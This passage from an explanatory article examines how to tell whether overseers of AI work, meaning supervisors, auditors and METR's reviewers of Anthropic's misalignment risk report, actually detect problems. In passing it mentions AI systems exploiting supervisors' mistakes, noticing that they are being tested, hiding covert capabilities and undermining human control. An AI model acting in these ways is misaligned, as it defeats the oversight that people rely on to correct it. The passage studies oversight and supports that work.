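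He can also extrapolate. Suppose supervisors achieve a D of 0.6 when the system is slightly more able than they are, 0.5 when the gap is larger and 0.4 when it is larger still. He could reasonably expect about 0.3 at the next step, where the supervisors are the best experts in the world. No one could confirm that figure, and the trend might not continue if a more able system learned to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, but knowing the trend is still better than having no measurement.

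### Examining the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing an inspector's understanding instead of his verdicts. Their comprehension audits are for the researchers and engineers at AI developers who direct AI agents and accept what the agents produce.

Auditors pick a contribution, which is a unit of work such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of separate edits. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, novel or show signs of careless review. They prepare without telling the people responsible which contribution they chose, then call them to a meeting at short notice so that they have little time to cram.

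The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it adequately. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what experts in the field understand.

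The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with gaps to fix, or a failure. A single critical gap causes a failure, which halts the release or internal use of any system that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the halt normally stays in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, which is meant to make them more candid.

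This is random supervision of the human supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues expect it to change behaviour as well as detect problems. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

A pass would not show that the work is right. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension. A researcher could explain every line of a test for scheming and still not realise that the model under test can see the test's file name. Understanding the test makes it possible to notice such a flaw, but doesn't guarantee that the researcher will.

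### Who is competent to grade the answers?

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have the technical qualifications of subject-matter experts, access to the developer's code and enough time to learn its methods. Auditors may prepare with AI help but must conduct and grade the meeting from their own understanding. A review board watches for auditors who rely too much on AI or apply different standards, but its members must also be able to recognise a bad audit.

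Judging an explanation can be easier than judging the work. An auditor who asks why a team excluded some data may recognise an evasive answer without knowing the right one, and can keep asking. A contributor who believes a wrong explanation from an AI system is harder to catch. He will repeat it fluently, and an auditor who finds it plausible will pass him.

The proposal includes a calculation of how many audits a developer needs. If the people responsible for contributions understand a quarter of them poorly, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. This assumes that auditors always recognise poor understanding. The table extends the calculation to auditors who make mistakes.

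| Auditors | Chance of at least one failure if a quarter of contributions are poorly understood | Chance of at least one failure if all are well understood |
|---|---|---|
| h = 1, f = 0 | 99% | 0% |
| h = 0.3, f = 0 | 73% | 0% |
| h = 0.3, f = 0.1 | 94% | 83% |

With the auditors in the last row, a developer would usually see a failure whether or not his staff understood their work.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, with two auditors grading separately and a target of at least 90 per cent agreement. They intend the target to test whether the grading rules are clear, not whether the grades are correct.

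Suppose there are only two grades, and two auditors each pass 95 per cent of topics at random without listening to the answers. They agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of the time, so they meet the target even though their D is zero. Two auditors who each give the right grade 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, agree only 82 per cent of the time and miss the target. Statistical corrections for chance agreement would give the first pair a score of zero, but they don't remove mistakes that both auditors make for the same reason.

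Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot finds few gaps, they cannot tell whether the staff understand their work or the audits are ineffective. The organisers could find out by including people whose understanding they already know, such as a team that built the system by hand and a team that had only read an AI-written summary of it. Auditors who could not tell these teams apart should not have the authority to halt a release.

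### A video from every author

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a simpler test of understanding. Every submission for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC added the requirement because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

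According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and an author must appear in it and give the talk personally. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The video is a weaker test than a comprehension audit because nobody can interrupt with a question, so an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI system. But the video test covers everyone. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, and watching a 25-minute video for each would take about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The proposed pilot of comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or around 45 hours per audit if they conduct 22.

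The graders at STOC are experts in the field, and they still mainly evaluate the paper. This is sensible because a proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it. Rejecting such a paper would be a false alarm if the only aim were to find true theorems. But the conference also wants speakers who can answer questions about their results, so the author's understanding matters in itself.

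### An outside inspector who doubted the method

An outside organisation can inspect a developer's assessment of the danger of its own AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment in its models, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. It based this partly on the claims that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It listed as limitations that the models might have greater covert capabilities, and be more aware of being tested, than Anthropic believed.

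Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

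Their doubt is about the assessment's hit rate, meaning how often it detects a high risk when there is one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If the hit rate is 90 per cent, a reassuring result lowers the chance of high risk to about 1 per cent. If the hit rate is 20 per cent, the same result lowers it only to about 9 per cent, so the reader learns almost nothing. A developer could estimate the hit rate for known kinds of fault by running the assessment on models that have them.

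The review was a fairly light inspection. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. They agreed that the risk was low partly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason will weaken as the models improve.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for conventional auditing. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published tests. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with an accepted standard, while an auditor of AI risk also has to judge whether the standard is sound.

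More access does not remove this problem. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders cannot examine the redacted evidence to check whether METR judged it well.
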